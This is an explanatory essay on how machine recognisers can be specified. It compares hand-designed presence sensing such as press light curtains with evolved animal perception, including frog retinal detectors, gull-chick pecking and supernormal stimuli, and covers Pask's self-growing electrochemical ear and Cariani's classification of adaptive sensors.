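# Specifying what a sensor should recognise: hand-written recognisers, evolved perception and robots among people

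## The argument and the terms it needs

Machine perception is the branch of engineering that studies how a machine can turn physical signals, such as light or heat, into a report of what is around it. Animals do something similar with eyes, ears and skin, and nobody wrote down for them what food or a predator looks like. Since the 1970s, some roboticists and philosophers have drawn lessons for machines from what evolution achieved. One lesson is that engineers cannot write down in advance how a machine should recognise something as varied as a person, so they should let recognition arise by selection or by training on examples.

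How plausible that is depends on what the machine has to recognise. Some factory presses have a light curtain across the front, a row of light beams with receivers opposite. When anything breaks a beam, the press stops or will not start, according to OSHAcademy, a workplace safety training site. But a household robot that collects clothes from the floor and puts them in the washing machine must tell a sleeping child from a pile of laundry.

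Both machines have a sensor, a device (in animals, an organ) that turns a physical quantity into a signal. Only the robot needs a recogniser, meaning anything that takes sensor signals and indicates that a thing of a certain category is present. The press's circuit gives the same signal for an arm and a cardboard box, and the press stops for both. Engineers call this presence sensing.

The designer of a light curtain needs to know little, and most of it is what the curtain must detect, how fast a hand moves and how quickly the press stops. *Presence Sensing Devices*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), distinguishes curtains around the perimeter of a machine, where widely spaced beams are enough to detect a whole body, from curtains at the point where the tool comes down, which must protect fingers and hands. The hand's speed and the press's stopping time together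 determine how far away the beams must be. This is a closed task, meaning that its relevant situations can be listed in advance, or bounded in advance by a few measured quantities.

It stays closed only as long as people keep it closed. In OSHA (1998), a letter to a Tennessee manufacturer, the agency rejected a light curtain on a press because employees might inadvertently walk into the press bed while the machine was operational. Someone standing inside the bed is past the beams and no longer interrupts them. The layout of the workplace allowed a situation that the device did not cover, even though the physics of the curtain had not changed.

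The robot's task is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing relevant situations its designers did not list. The child may lie under a blanket, half inside the laundry basket, or next to a doll of about the same size. In *Robots That Rove* (1985), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that a mobile robot is free to search a diverse world for "just the combination that will mess up your plan".

### Misses, false alarms and three meanings of "specify"

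A miss is a failure to report a thing that is present, and a false alarm is a report of a thing that is absent. If the robot misses the child, it may try to put the child in the washing machine. If it takes the laundry for a child, some clothes stay on the floor. Suppose that a child is there in a fraction *p* of cases, that the robot misses a share *m* of the children and raises a false alarm over a share *f* of the laundry piles, and that the two errors cost *c*ₘ and *c*<sub>f</sub>. The expected cost per case is then

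*p · m · c*ₘ + (1 − *p*) · *f · c*<sub>f</sub>.

With a given recogniser, designers can usually lower *m* only by letting *f* rise. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to this trade-off. If one pile in 10,000 is really a child, a program that always reports "laundry" is right 99.99% of the time but misses every child. Someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because a sensor can't measure this.

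Presence sensing settles the trade-off crudely, by treating everything as if it were a person. This regularly causes needless stops, which factories have found ways to avoid. The Safety Mag's *Know the benefits and limitations of light curtains, mats, new technologies* describes "muting", in which the system temporarily disables the whole sensing field during a non-hazardous part of the machine's cycle, often while pallets enter or leave. The circuit cannot tell a pallet from a worker, so a muted light curtain detects neither.

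A specification states, before a system is built, what the system must do. People who complain that nobody can specify what a person looks like to a machine may mean that nobody can define the category, write the mechanism or set the test of success. In the robot's case, it is possible to do one of these without the others.

A sleeping child is fairly easy to define as a living human being, below some age, who is asleep. The age limit might be debatable, but an adult who walked into the room would rarely doubt whether a sleeping child was there. A camera, however, does not measure "living" or "human", so the definition gives a programmer almost nothing to work with.

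Writing the mechanism means stating the steps that lead from the signals to the report. The programmer might try detecting warmth, but clothes fresh from the dryer are also warm, and a thick duvet can hide a child's warmth. Breathing moves a blanket, but so does an electric fan. Each new rule handles a known exception, and the next house presents another. Such a mechanism is hand-specified, meaning that a designer's explicit choices determine it, without selection or training. A long enough list of rules may work. The fact that nobody has yet written one would be weaker evidence against this than a reason why nobody could.

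The same programmer can still test the recogniser without having solved any of this. She photographs several thousand rooms, asks people to mark the children, runs the recogniser on the pictures and accepts it if misses and false alarms stay below stated rates. The test requires only that people can label the photographs, which they can. Its weakness is the choice of rooms, because it covers only what somebody thought to include or happened to photograph.

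All of this is possible with the light curtain. The category is any opaque object above a certain width, a wiring diagram can show the whole mechanism, and an inspector can push a rod between the beams to see whether the press stops.

### The argument in premises

Put as a series of steps, the argument from animals runs roughly as follows.

1. Animals recognise complex and variable categories, such as prey, predators and their own kind.
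2. Nobody specified how they should do it.
3. Natural selection acted only on consequences: on whether an animal ate, escaped or bred, whatever went on inside its recogniser.
4. Hand specification fails for tasks whose relevant situations nobody can list in advance.
5. So engineers who face such a task should let the recogniser arise, by selection or by learning.

The statements about animals are empirical, and few people would dispute them in outline. The claim that hand specification fails is also empirical, but it is about engineering and much less certain. Failed attempts can support it, but one good hand-written recogniser of people could refute it, at least for that category.

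The conclusion does not follow as it stands. It requires that engineers have the resources for enough selection or training, that there is some assurance the result will be safe enough for its use, and that no other remedy is available. There often is another remedy, as with the light curtain, where engineers change the workplace until the task is closed and then write the specification by hand.

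The word "specified" also shifts in meaning. Nobody defined prey for animals or designed the wiring of their eyes, and selection acted as a test that nobody had set. A robot's makers, however, always have to decide which robots count as successes. At most, then, the argument excuses engineers from writing the mechanism, and it gives them no reason to think they can do without a test.

### Moravec, Brooks and the Sussex group

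Moravec argued from evolution for many years, and his emphasis shifted. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot*, Moravec (1980) argued "by analogy with natural evolution" for building robots that move about. He observed that animals that stay in one place have no imaging eyes or complex nervous systems, while good eyes and relative intelligence appeared separately in the line leading to mammals and in the octopus and squid. He explained this by the many different situations a moving creature meets, which reward general techniques over specialised ones. This contrast is close to the distinction between open-ended and closed tasks. He also proposed that researchers try different approaches and judge programs by how well they work, whatever theory lay behind them.

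The best-known version is in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988). Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Others came to call this Moravec's paradox. He attributed the difference to how long each ability had been evolving. The sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.

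In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) traced the thought to the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best of the resulting robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Two decades later, a desk-sized machine could play chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but the only robotic devices available for finding and moving the pieces were complex and unreliable.

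Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar point in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) using the history of life on Earth. Most of that history passed before vertebrates appeared, and writing and expert knowledge arrived in the last few thousand years. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense its surroundings and move about in them.

Neither Moravec nor Brooks went so far as to conclude that engineers should stop writing recognisers. Moravec wanted researchers to imitate the evolution of animal minds by adding abilities a few at a time, and in 1991 he listed neural networks among the well-publicised fads that he said bog down on real problems. He said the vision programs that worked relied on massive numerical computation, with statistics and geometry, though he expected later robots to learn by a kind of conditioning. Brooks built his robots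 in layers, wiring in simple behaviours by hand and debugging them before adding the next layer, although in 1991 he too proposed evolving robot programs. So one can accept that perception took evolution a very long time to produce and still design it.

*Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1992), from a group at the University of Sussex, argues most clearly from evolution's record to a method. It starts from the claim that a designer has to foresee how the parts of a control system will interact with each other and with the world, and that the number of possible interactions can grow much faster than the number of parts. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff therefore proposed breeding control systems with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and mutates and recombines the better ones. Natural evolution, they wrote, "is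 the existence proof for the viability of this approach, given appropriate resources".

They said explicitly that people need not assume anything about how a robot would achieve a behaviour, as long as the evaluation function included that behaviour, directly or implicitly. Their own experiments show how much the choice of function matters. They simulated a small wheeled robot with whiskers and bumpers and evolved networks to steer it, with 40 candidates in each of 50 generations. In one task the score was the area enclosed by the robot's path, and they chose by hand whether a candidate's fitness was its average score over several runs or its worst. With the average, the evolved robots did better on average but sometimes very badly. With the worst, the average and worst scores were much closer together, and they judged the result far more robust. These robots wandered among walls and pillars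 without recognising anything, so the experiments support the method only for simple steering by touch (machines that evolved their own sensing hardware are a separate case).

### Possible, affordable and safe

The first objection is that an existence proof shows only that a thing is possible, not whether anyone can afford it or would be safe beside it. It also doesn't show which method to use. Moravec himself compared artificial intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people achieved it by designing aircraft.

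John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised the point about method much earlier, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that it was fallacious to argue for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them, because "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", though he allowed that he might have misread Moravec. McCarthy thought that the computers of the day, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision, which contradicts the view that hand specification must fail. He also suspected that most of evolution's two billion years had gone into the lower levels of life, perhaps before sexual reproduction. If so, the age of a lineage is a poor measure of how much evolution its eyes required.

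A more recent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, doubts that there is a paradox to explain. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested it. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and those that are hard for both, so the tasks they do discuss are bound to show a reversal. He finds the evolutionary explanation "highly dubious", and points out that object recognition, once a standard example of a hard problem, improved dramatically around 2012. Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) gives a similar date for marking each cat in a photograph. This weakens the case for using evolutionary time to forecast which tasks will be hard for machines. It weakens the case for letting recognisers arise less, since Narayanan credits the improvement to deep learning, in which training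 sets the recogniser's inner workings.

The most careful estimates of the computing that evolution would need are for a much larger goal, human-level intelligence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers reaching it by rerunning evolution on a computer. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10²⁴, raised this to 10²⁵ to include other animals, and assumed that a billion years of evolution would be simulated in one year. This would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The upper figure is 10²⁵ neurons, times 10¹⁰ operations per second for each, times 10⁹ for the compression of time. The most powerful supercomputer of the time provided 10¹⁶ operations per second, and they thought that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Cleverer search might reduce the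 requirement by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25, but they found no good basis for an estimate. A recogniser of children is far simpler than a human mind, so these figures do not rule one out, but they show that "given appropriate resources" can mean far more computing than anyone has.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that evolution's success may be misleading as evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. However rarely intelligence evolves, every intelligent observer will live on a planet where it did. This problem seems to apply less to perception, because the octopus evolved its eyes separately from ours and we would exist whether or not it had.

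Safety raises a different difficulty. Selection worked through failure on an enormous scale, as animals with poor recognisers starved or were eaten. No one will let a household robot learn to recognise sleeping children by picking them up. Harvey and colleagues planned to run most of their trials in simulation because real ones would take too long, though they had "strong doubts" about whether that would work in the long run. For the household robot, simulation would also keep children safe during training, but somebody has to build the simulated bedroom, and whatever that person fails to imagine will be missing from the training. They also thought it might be unnecessary to analyse how an evolved network works, as long as one could assess how well it behaves. That is reasonable for a robot wandering around an office. In a house with a child, however, nearly all the assurance that the unanalysed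 robot is safe would have to come from the assessment, and nobody can list everything to assess in an open-ended task.

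## How natural selection built recognisers without a specification

Natural selection also produced organs that handle situations nobody had listed, without any statement of what an organ was for. It requires that animals differ slightly, that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave, and that offspring resemble their parents. A small sea animal, for example, might have a patch of light-sensitive cells on its skin that can register only that the light has dimmed. In some individuals the patch happens to lie in a shallow dent, whose rim shades part of it when light comes from the side. Those individuals turn away from an approaching shadow a little more reliably, so slightly more of them survive to breed, and their young inherit the dent. Once most of the population has a dent, a deeper one gives the same kind of advantage over a shallow one, and no step depends on where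 the sequence will end.

### The eye and the middle ear

In *A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve* (1994), Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger, biologists at Lund University, calculated how long such a sequence might take. They started with a flat layer of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. They altered this structure in steps of 1% and kept the changes that, by optical calculations, sharpened the image it could form. The layers sank into a cup, the mouth of the cup narrowed, and protein gathered in the transparent filling until it bent light like a lens. It took 1,829 steps to reach an eye like a fish's. If all the steps had lengthened a single part, that part would have grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁸²⁹, or about 80 million.

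To convert steps into generations they used a formula from animal breeding, in which the change in a trait per generation is the product of its heritability, the intensity of selection and the amount of variation. They chose low values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, which give a change of 0.00005, or 0.005%, per generation. The number of generations *n* then follows from

1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹,

which gives *n* ≈ 364,000. For a small animal that breeds once a year, this is less than half a million years.

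*The Evolution of Complex Organs*, an article in a journal for biology teachers, points out that Nilsson and Pelger's work is a theoretical model with no simulated animals living or dying in it, although people sometimes call it a simulation. Nilsson and Pelger took the light-sensitive cells as given and left out the nerves that would use the image. They also supplied a target, the sharpness of the image, which real selection lacks. A sharper image helps an animal only if the animal does something better because of it, and the gain has to outweigh the resources needed to grow and run the eye. The calculation is good evidence that a path of small improvements exists and that there was enough time to follow it, but it does not address how an animal with a good eye recognises anything.

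The middle ear evolved less directly. Mammals have three small bones that carry vibrations from the eardrum to the inner ear. The innermost, the stapes, evolved from a bone that braces the jaw and helps move the gill cover in fish. The other two once formed the jaw joint. Manley, Lukashkin and colleagues (2018), in *The Mammalian Ear*, explain that a new jaw joint evolved as the ancestors of mammals changed how they fed. The bones of the old joint, now redundant, happened to lie between the skin behind the lower jaw and the stapes, where they could pass on vibrations.

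The three bones of the mammalian middle ear made high-frequency hearing possible, but they cannot have evolved for that reason, because mammals evolved high-frequency hearing only long after they had the bones. Below 10 kHz, the three bones work much like the single bone in a bird's ear.

Selection can also make a sense worse. The ancestors of snakes had normal middle ears, but snakes lost the eardrum as their jaws became able to stretch around large prey. They now hear poorly, and nothing above about 1 kHz, but they can live for a long time on one meal. Manley and colleagues describe another trade-off, in which a genetic change to one membrane of the mammalian inner ear can help it separate frequencies more sharply. They suggest that this would bring the ear close to the limit at which it can still reliably detect weak sounds. For an animal with many predators, hearing one matters more than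 identifying it.

### What the frog's eye detects

A frog hunts by sight, so something in its nervous system must pick out a fly from the image. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, found that the eye itself does much of this. They opened a flap of bone in the frog's skull and recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve with an electrode. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across, and they moved objects over the inner surface with a magnet on the outside. They used things a frog would eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes, whereas earlier physiologists had mostly flashed small spots of light.

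Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes:

- Contrast detectors fired when a sharp edge entered a small region, about 2° of the frog's view, and went on firing if the edge stopped there.
- Convexity detectors responded to small dark objects with a curved or pointed outline.
- Moving-edge detectors watched about 12° and responded to any distinguishable edge, but only while it moved.
- Dimming detectors, with the largest regions at about 15°, responded when the light fell.

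All four worked in much the same way in bright and in very dim light.

The convexity detectors impressed Lettvin and colleagues most. If a detector's region was about 7° across, a dark square 8° wide produced a good response when it entered corner first, but none when it entered with a straight edge first. A detector did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They wrote that they had been tempted to call these detectors "bug perceivers".

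Such a fibre responds to things that are small, dark, curved and moving against their background, and around a pond many such things are edible. It contains nothing that corresponds to a definition of an insect. A proxy cue is a simple feature that usually accompanies a category and that an animal or machine uses in place of the category itself. The frog's proxy cues lead to both misses and false alarms. According to Lettvin and colleagues, a frog will starve to death surrounded by motionless food (a series of misses) and will leap at any small object moved like an insect (a false alarm).

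The name "bug perceiver" may still overstate what the fibres do. Lettvin and colleagues recorded from frogs that lay still under a moist cloth, so they could not link the firing of a fibre to a leap. The German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied behaviour and nerve cells together in toads, work he summarised in *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior* (1974). He put a hungry toad in a glass vessel, moved pieces of card around it and counted how often it turned towards them. When he lengthened a small card in the direction of travel, so that it moved rather like a worm, the toad turned more often. When he lengthened it at right angles to the direction of travel, so that an identical stripe moved side-on, the toad turned less often and eventually ignored it.

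Fibres from the toad's retina hardly distinguished between the two stripes, but some cells in the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain where those fibres end, did. When Ewert damaged a neighbouring region of the brain, toads snapped at almost anything that moved, including large objects they would normally shrink from. So a toad's recogniser for prey includes much of its brain as well as its eyes, and depends partly on this neighbouring region to suppress the response to everything else.

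### Dummies and gull chicks

The Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen studied recognition by changing what an animal saw and watching what it did. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) argued that innate behaviour responds to only a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, even if the sense organs pick up the rest. A robin with a territory will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a stuffed young robin whose breast is still brown. Male sticklebacks attacked crude models with red bellies far more than lifelike ones without red. The same model provoked a fight when Tinbergen held it head down and courtship when he held it head up. A male that had never seen another stickleback reacted the same way, so it had not learned these cues from other fish.

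The best-known experiments concern herring gulls. The adult has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip, and when a hungry chick pecks at the patch, the parent brings up food. Tinbergen describes an early test by the zoologist Friedrich Goethe, who offered chicks two stuffed heads, one with its patch painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two incubator-hatched chicks also preferred red, but four chicks are a small sample.

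Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck ran much larger tests, which they published in 1950 as *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick*. They showed chicks model heads, each with some feature altered. The colour of the head made little difference, but the patch and the shape of the bill mattered a good deal.

In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) note that the chicks in Tinbergen's original data pecked most at a black patch, which the usual account of the colour result leaves out. Tinbergen had presented the red-patched head more often than the others. He later blamed this for the result and adjusted his figures, but he never ran the corrected experiment. Using replicas of his models, ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions. When they showed red more often, it again failed to come first, because the chicks lost interest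 in it. When they showed all the models equally often, the order of the others stayed the same but red came first, confirming the preference that Tinbergen's own data had not established.

These counts depend on the procedure, as a study of a related gull shows. In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested chicks from an island in the Bristol Channel. They pecked at a flat picture of a head about as often as at a real one. The standard model drew about 20 pecks in 30 seconds in one series of trials, but only about 10 in another. Ross-Smith thought the more attractive dummies in the first series had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. Comparisons within one series are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies.

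Chicks also respond more strongly to some patches than to others. Ross-Smith found that small or blurred patches drew fewer pecks. Velando, Kim and Noguera (2013), in *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot on the parental bill*, found that even the ordinary variation in patch size among adults changed how strongly chicks begged.

The evidence for one of the classic cues is weaker. Tinbergen reported that birds fled from cardboard shapes with short necks, whatever the wings and tail looked like, and he took a short neck to be the sign of a bird of prey. Schleidt, Shalter and Moura-Neto (2011) reviewed the research in *The Hawk/Goose Story* and concluded that familiarity explained the result, at least in young turkeys, which got used to shapes that often passed over them and were alarmed by rare ones. Rarity is still a reasonable proxy for a hawk, because harmless birds overhead usually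 far outnumber hawks.

### Exaggerated stimuli and evolutionary traps

Of the dummies they were shown, herring gull chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, even though it did not look like a gull. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus, an altered version of a natural stimulus that produces a stronger response than the natural one. Ross-Smith confirmed the effect in lesser black-backed gulls, whose chicks pecked the rod more than any of six other models. The effect may not be equally strong in every gull species. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, found that a standard bill drew significantly more pecks than a short or rounded one, but not significantly more than a very long, thin one.

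Researchers have not settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that it resembles the bill as a chick first sees it when crouching in the nest, but Ross-Smith found little support for this. She found some evidence that the rod appeals to an inborn food preference, since chicks also preferred food that was red, thin or marked with white stripes. She could not rule out that the response is a useless by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

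All three are compatible with a more general explanation. Suppose that on a scale of redness the parent's patch scores 6 and everything else in the nest scores below 3. One chick pecks most at a score of 6 and less at anything redder. Another pecks more as redness increases, all the way up to 10. Nothing in the nest scores above 6, so the two chicks behave alike there and get the same food, and selection cannot favour either rule. Their behaviour differs only when they see something redder than the patch, such as a scientist's painted rod.

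Male jewel beetles in Western Australia encountered a similar object that no scientist had designed. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and dimpled. The bottles were larger, shiny and brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz put out four bottles, and two of them attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles altogether, and none left until somebody removed it. One kept trying to mate while ants bit it. This brief field observation does not separate the effects of colour, size and bumps, but it shows that responding to a cue that had served its ancestors well can cause a male to lose its chance to breed, and possibly its life.

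The cuckoo chick is often given as a natural example of a supernormal stimulus, but the evidence is more complicated. Small birds feed a cuckoo chick that may be several times their own size. Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) studied one host, the reed warbler, in *Nestling Cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, Exploit Hosts with Begging Calls That Mimic a Brood*. The warblers brought a single cuckoo about as much food as a whole brood of their own. They brought less to a blackbird chick of similar size, until the researchers played recordings of a begging cuckoo beside the nest. The cuckoo's rapid call sounds like several hungry chicks. Noble and colleagues found in 1999 that the cuckoo's red mouth was not a supernormal stimulus for three common hosts. So the warblers may be responding normally to what sounds like a full nest, using the calls as a proxy for their own brood's hunger, which fails when a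 cuckoo makes the calls.

Biologists speak of an evolutionary trap when a change in the environment makes a once reliable cue lead animals into harmful choices. Such traps matter for conservation because people now change environments faster than many species can adapt. Mayflies, for example, find water to lay their eggs in by detecting the horizontally polarised light it reflects. *Reducing the Maladaptive Attractiveness of Solar Panels to Polarotactic Insects* (Horváth and colleagues, 2010) reports that the degree of polarisation reached about 100% for light reflected from solar panels and was typically 30 to 70% for water. Mayflies tried to lay eggs on the panels more often than on water, and eggs laid on panels die. Breaking up the panels with white borders made them 10 to 26 times less attractive, although the insects still followed the same rule.

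*Why Flying Insects Gather at Artificial Light* (Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues, 2024) revised the explanation of how lamps trap insects. High-speed footage showed that insects tilted their backs towards the lamp rather than flying straight at it, which made them circle, stall or flip over and crash. For most of evolutionary history the sky was the brightest part of the surroundings, even at night, so an insect that kept its back to the light stayed the right way up. Near a lamp, the brightest direction is no longer reliably up. This explains why insects are trapped close to a light, but not necessarily why others arrive from far away.

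### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A recogniser can also be wrong most of the time and still serve an animal well. Suppose that a hare hears a rustle, and that the probability of a predator is *p*. Fleeing from nothing costs the hare *F* in energy and lost feeding. Staying when there is a predator costs it *M*. On average, fleeing costs (1 − *p*)*F* and staying costs *pM*, so the hare does better to flee when

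*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If *F* is 1 and *M* is 99, the hare should flee whenever the chance of a predator is greater than 1 in 100. Now suppose that 2 rustles in every 100 come from a predator, and that the hare cannot tell which ones. Over 100 rustles, a hare that always flees is wrong 98 times and loses 98, about half the 198 lost by a hare that always stays and is wrong only twice.

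A hare with better ears can be more selective about when it flees. If only 1 rustle in 1,000 comes from a predator, the hare should ignore most rustles and flee only from sounds that a predator is at least ten times as likely to make as the wind is (999 × 1/99 ≈ 10). The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the term "smoke detector principle" for accepting false alarms to avoid missing a real danger, as people do when they put up with an alarm that goes off over burnt toast to have one that never misses a fire.

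Natural selection sets the threshold for fleeing without any animal having to calculate it. A hare can go hungry if it flees too readily or be eaten if it flees too rarely, and either way it leaves fewer surviving young. Over generations, the threshold settles between these extremes. The makers of a laundry robot would have to use their own judgement to weigh the consequences of the same kinds of error.

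Field data on this rule are scarce, but some exist for reed warblers. A warbler that tries to throw a cuckoo's egg out of its nest sometimes throws out one of its own. In *Recognition Errors and Probability of Parasitism Determine Whether Reed Warblers Should Accept or Reject Mimetic Cuckoo Eggs*, Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) estimated the losses from experiments with model eggs. They calculated that rejecting a well-matched egg benefits the warbler only if the share of nests in which cuckoos have laid exceeds a threshold somewhere between about 19 and 41%. The average in Britain was 6%, and the warblers mostly accepted such eggs. They rejected more after seeing a stuffed cuckoo at the nest, as the rule predicts when *p* rises. The wide range for the threshold shows how hard these losses are to measure, even in a bird studied for decades.

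The values of *p*, *F* and *M* that an animal's ancestors faced shaped its threshold. An evolved recogniser, meaning one that selection has shaped through its consequences, is therefore adjusted to what helped animals survive and breed in past environments, and it is accurate only as far as accuracy helped them do so. When the environment changes, selection can adjust the recogniser again, but only because animals with the old settings die or fail to breed.

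In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that replacing one version of a gene with a better one throughout a population typically takes about 30 times as many deaths as there are animals in one generation. Later geneticists objected that many of those animals would have died anyway, of hunger for instance, and that selection only affects which ones die. If so, Haldane's figure overstates the extra deaths selection causes.

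Australian black snakes eat frogs, and the cane toad, which people brought to Australia in 1935, looks like food to them but can kill them. In *An Invasive Species Induces Rapid Adaptive Change in a Native Predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) compared snakes from areas with and without toads. Snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them and more resistant to the poison. Phillips and Shine tried to teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey and failed, so learning is an unlikely explanation. The change took fewer than 23 generations and most likely happened because the snakes that ate toads left fewer young.

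## Machines that made their own sensors, from 1958 to the present

Engineers normally choose a machine's sensors before they build it. In the 1950s Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), tried to build machines that would develop their own. He wanted to start from raw materials with no set function and let the functions appear as the machine grew. He presented the results at a symposium of the National Physical Laboratory in November 1958.

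### An ear grown in a dish

Pask put several small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate, an iron salt, dissolved in acidic water. He connected them to a supply that could deliver only a limited current. Where the current was strongest, iron came out of the solution and formed a thin metal thread between electrodes. The thread conducted better than the liquid, so it carried more current. Threads that carried no current dissolved again. Because the total current was limited, a thread that drew more left less for the others, and over time some of the threads formed a stable network.

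Bird and Di Paolo write in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that these networks had a simple kind of memory. If Pask changed how the current was distributed, a new network slowly formed, but when he restored the original distribution, the old network tended to grow back. The longer it had grown the first time, the faster it returned. Pask often worked with Stafford Beer, who had set up a cybernetics group at a steel company. When they cut sections out of some threads and turned the current on, the threads grew to close the gaps.

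To train a network, Pask connected some of the electrodes to a device that displayed their output. Whenever the output was what he wanted, he raised the current, which let the structures active at that moment grow further but did not determine the shape of the new growth. The threads were sensitive to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the liquid, so any of these could affect the output, and the network could come to detect it.

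Beer dated the first ear to a night in 1956 or 1957. He and Pask hung a microphone out of an upstairs window over Baker Street in London, and as the dawn traffic began, Pask looked at the dish and said it was growing an ear. In later experiments, Pask trained a network to respond to a tone of about 50 Hz and then to distinguish it from one of about 100 Hz. Pask (1960) wrote in *The Natural History of Networks* that training took about half a day, and that a network that could already respond to sound learned to tell two sounds apart more quickly. The ear was a gap in the threads containing fine fibres that resonated with the tone.

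The evidence for all this is thin. Pask told his audience that he could give only a "qualitative assertion", and Beer later could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the network. Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. Later accounts also credit Pask with an acidity detector, but when the chairman of the 1960 discussion asked him about it, he mentioned only the ear and a magnetic receptor.

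It is also unclear how the street noise reached the threads. Beer remembered Pask reasoning that sound waves could act on the liquid directly, but a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal. If that signal went straight into the dish, a manufactured sensor detected the sound, and the threads only responded to its output.

If the ear worked as Pask described, someone had set the test it had to pass without designing its mechanism. Pask was open about the test, explaining that the network would get more current "if a structure that acts as a sense organ is constructed".

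### Cariani's classification

Pask's device might have remained a curiosity if Peter Cariani, who worked at a hearing research laboratory in Boston, had not built a theory around it. Cariani (1998) classifies robots and other devices by which of their parts can change with experience:

- In a fixed device, neither the sensors nor the link between signals and actions can change. Most production-line robots are of this kind.
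- A device with adaptive computation has fixed sensors but learns what to do with their signals. This covers almost everything that people now call machine learning.
- A device with adaptive sensors can alter its sensors or make new ones. In 1998 Cariani thought that Pask's were apparently the only artificial devices that had found for themselves what was relevant to a task.

He also allows for devices in which all the hardware can change. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues explained the classification with an analogy. A device with adaptive computation can form new words from an alphabet supplied by its designer, whereas one with adaptive sensors can add letters.

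Cariani infers from this that a device that learns with fixed sensors can at best make the distinctions their signals allow. If the designer left out something essential, no amount of computation on the remaining signals will replace it. He illustrates this with As and Bs plotted by two features, so intermixed that no straight line separates them. Adding a third feature, whether a letter is solid or drawn in outline, makes them easy to separate.

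Two different problems can produce such a plot. If the As and Bs are merely tangled, a more complicated boundary will separate them without a new feature. If an A and a B fall on exactly the same point, nothing will. Write *s*(*x*) for the signal that a situation *x* produces, and *r* for the rule that a recogniser applies to signals. Then, for any two situations *x* and *y*,

if *s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*), then *r*(*s*(*x*)) = *r*(*s*(*y*)), whatever *r* is.

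Nobody can dispute this part of Cariani's claim, but its importance depends on how often different situations produce the same signal.

A black-and-white camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce 256<sup>1,000,000</sup> different pictures, or about 10<sup>2,400,000</sup>. Its designer chose the pixels and shades but not how to group the pictures. A recogniser that separates sleeping children from laundry makes a distinction that the designer probably never considered. Technically, the recogniser only recombines pixel values, but few people would credit the distinction to the camera's designer, just as few would credit a novel's plot to the inventor of the alphabet.

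The camera limits what a system can recognise. A child completely hidden by a thick duvet may produce the same picture as a pillow under the same duvet, and all bedrooms produce the same picture in total darkness. An ordinary camera also does not register warmth, sound or smell. More training pictures would not help in these cases, but a heat sensor might.

A robot can get round part of the limit by acting on the world and sensing what happens, which Cariani calls active measurement. A robot that lifts a corner of the duvet gets a different picture from the same camera, and one that waits may see the duvet rise and fall. Cariani also suggests that groups of nerve cells in a brain can come to respond to a newly relevant pattern in sensory signals, which he counts as a new sensing function. A program that learns to find children in pictures does something similar. So by his account, the boundary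 between learning on a rich fixed sensor and making a new sensor is less sharp than in the classification.

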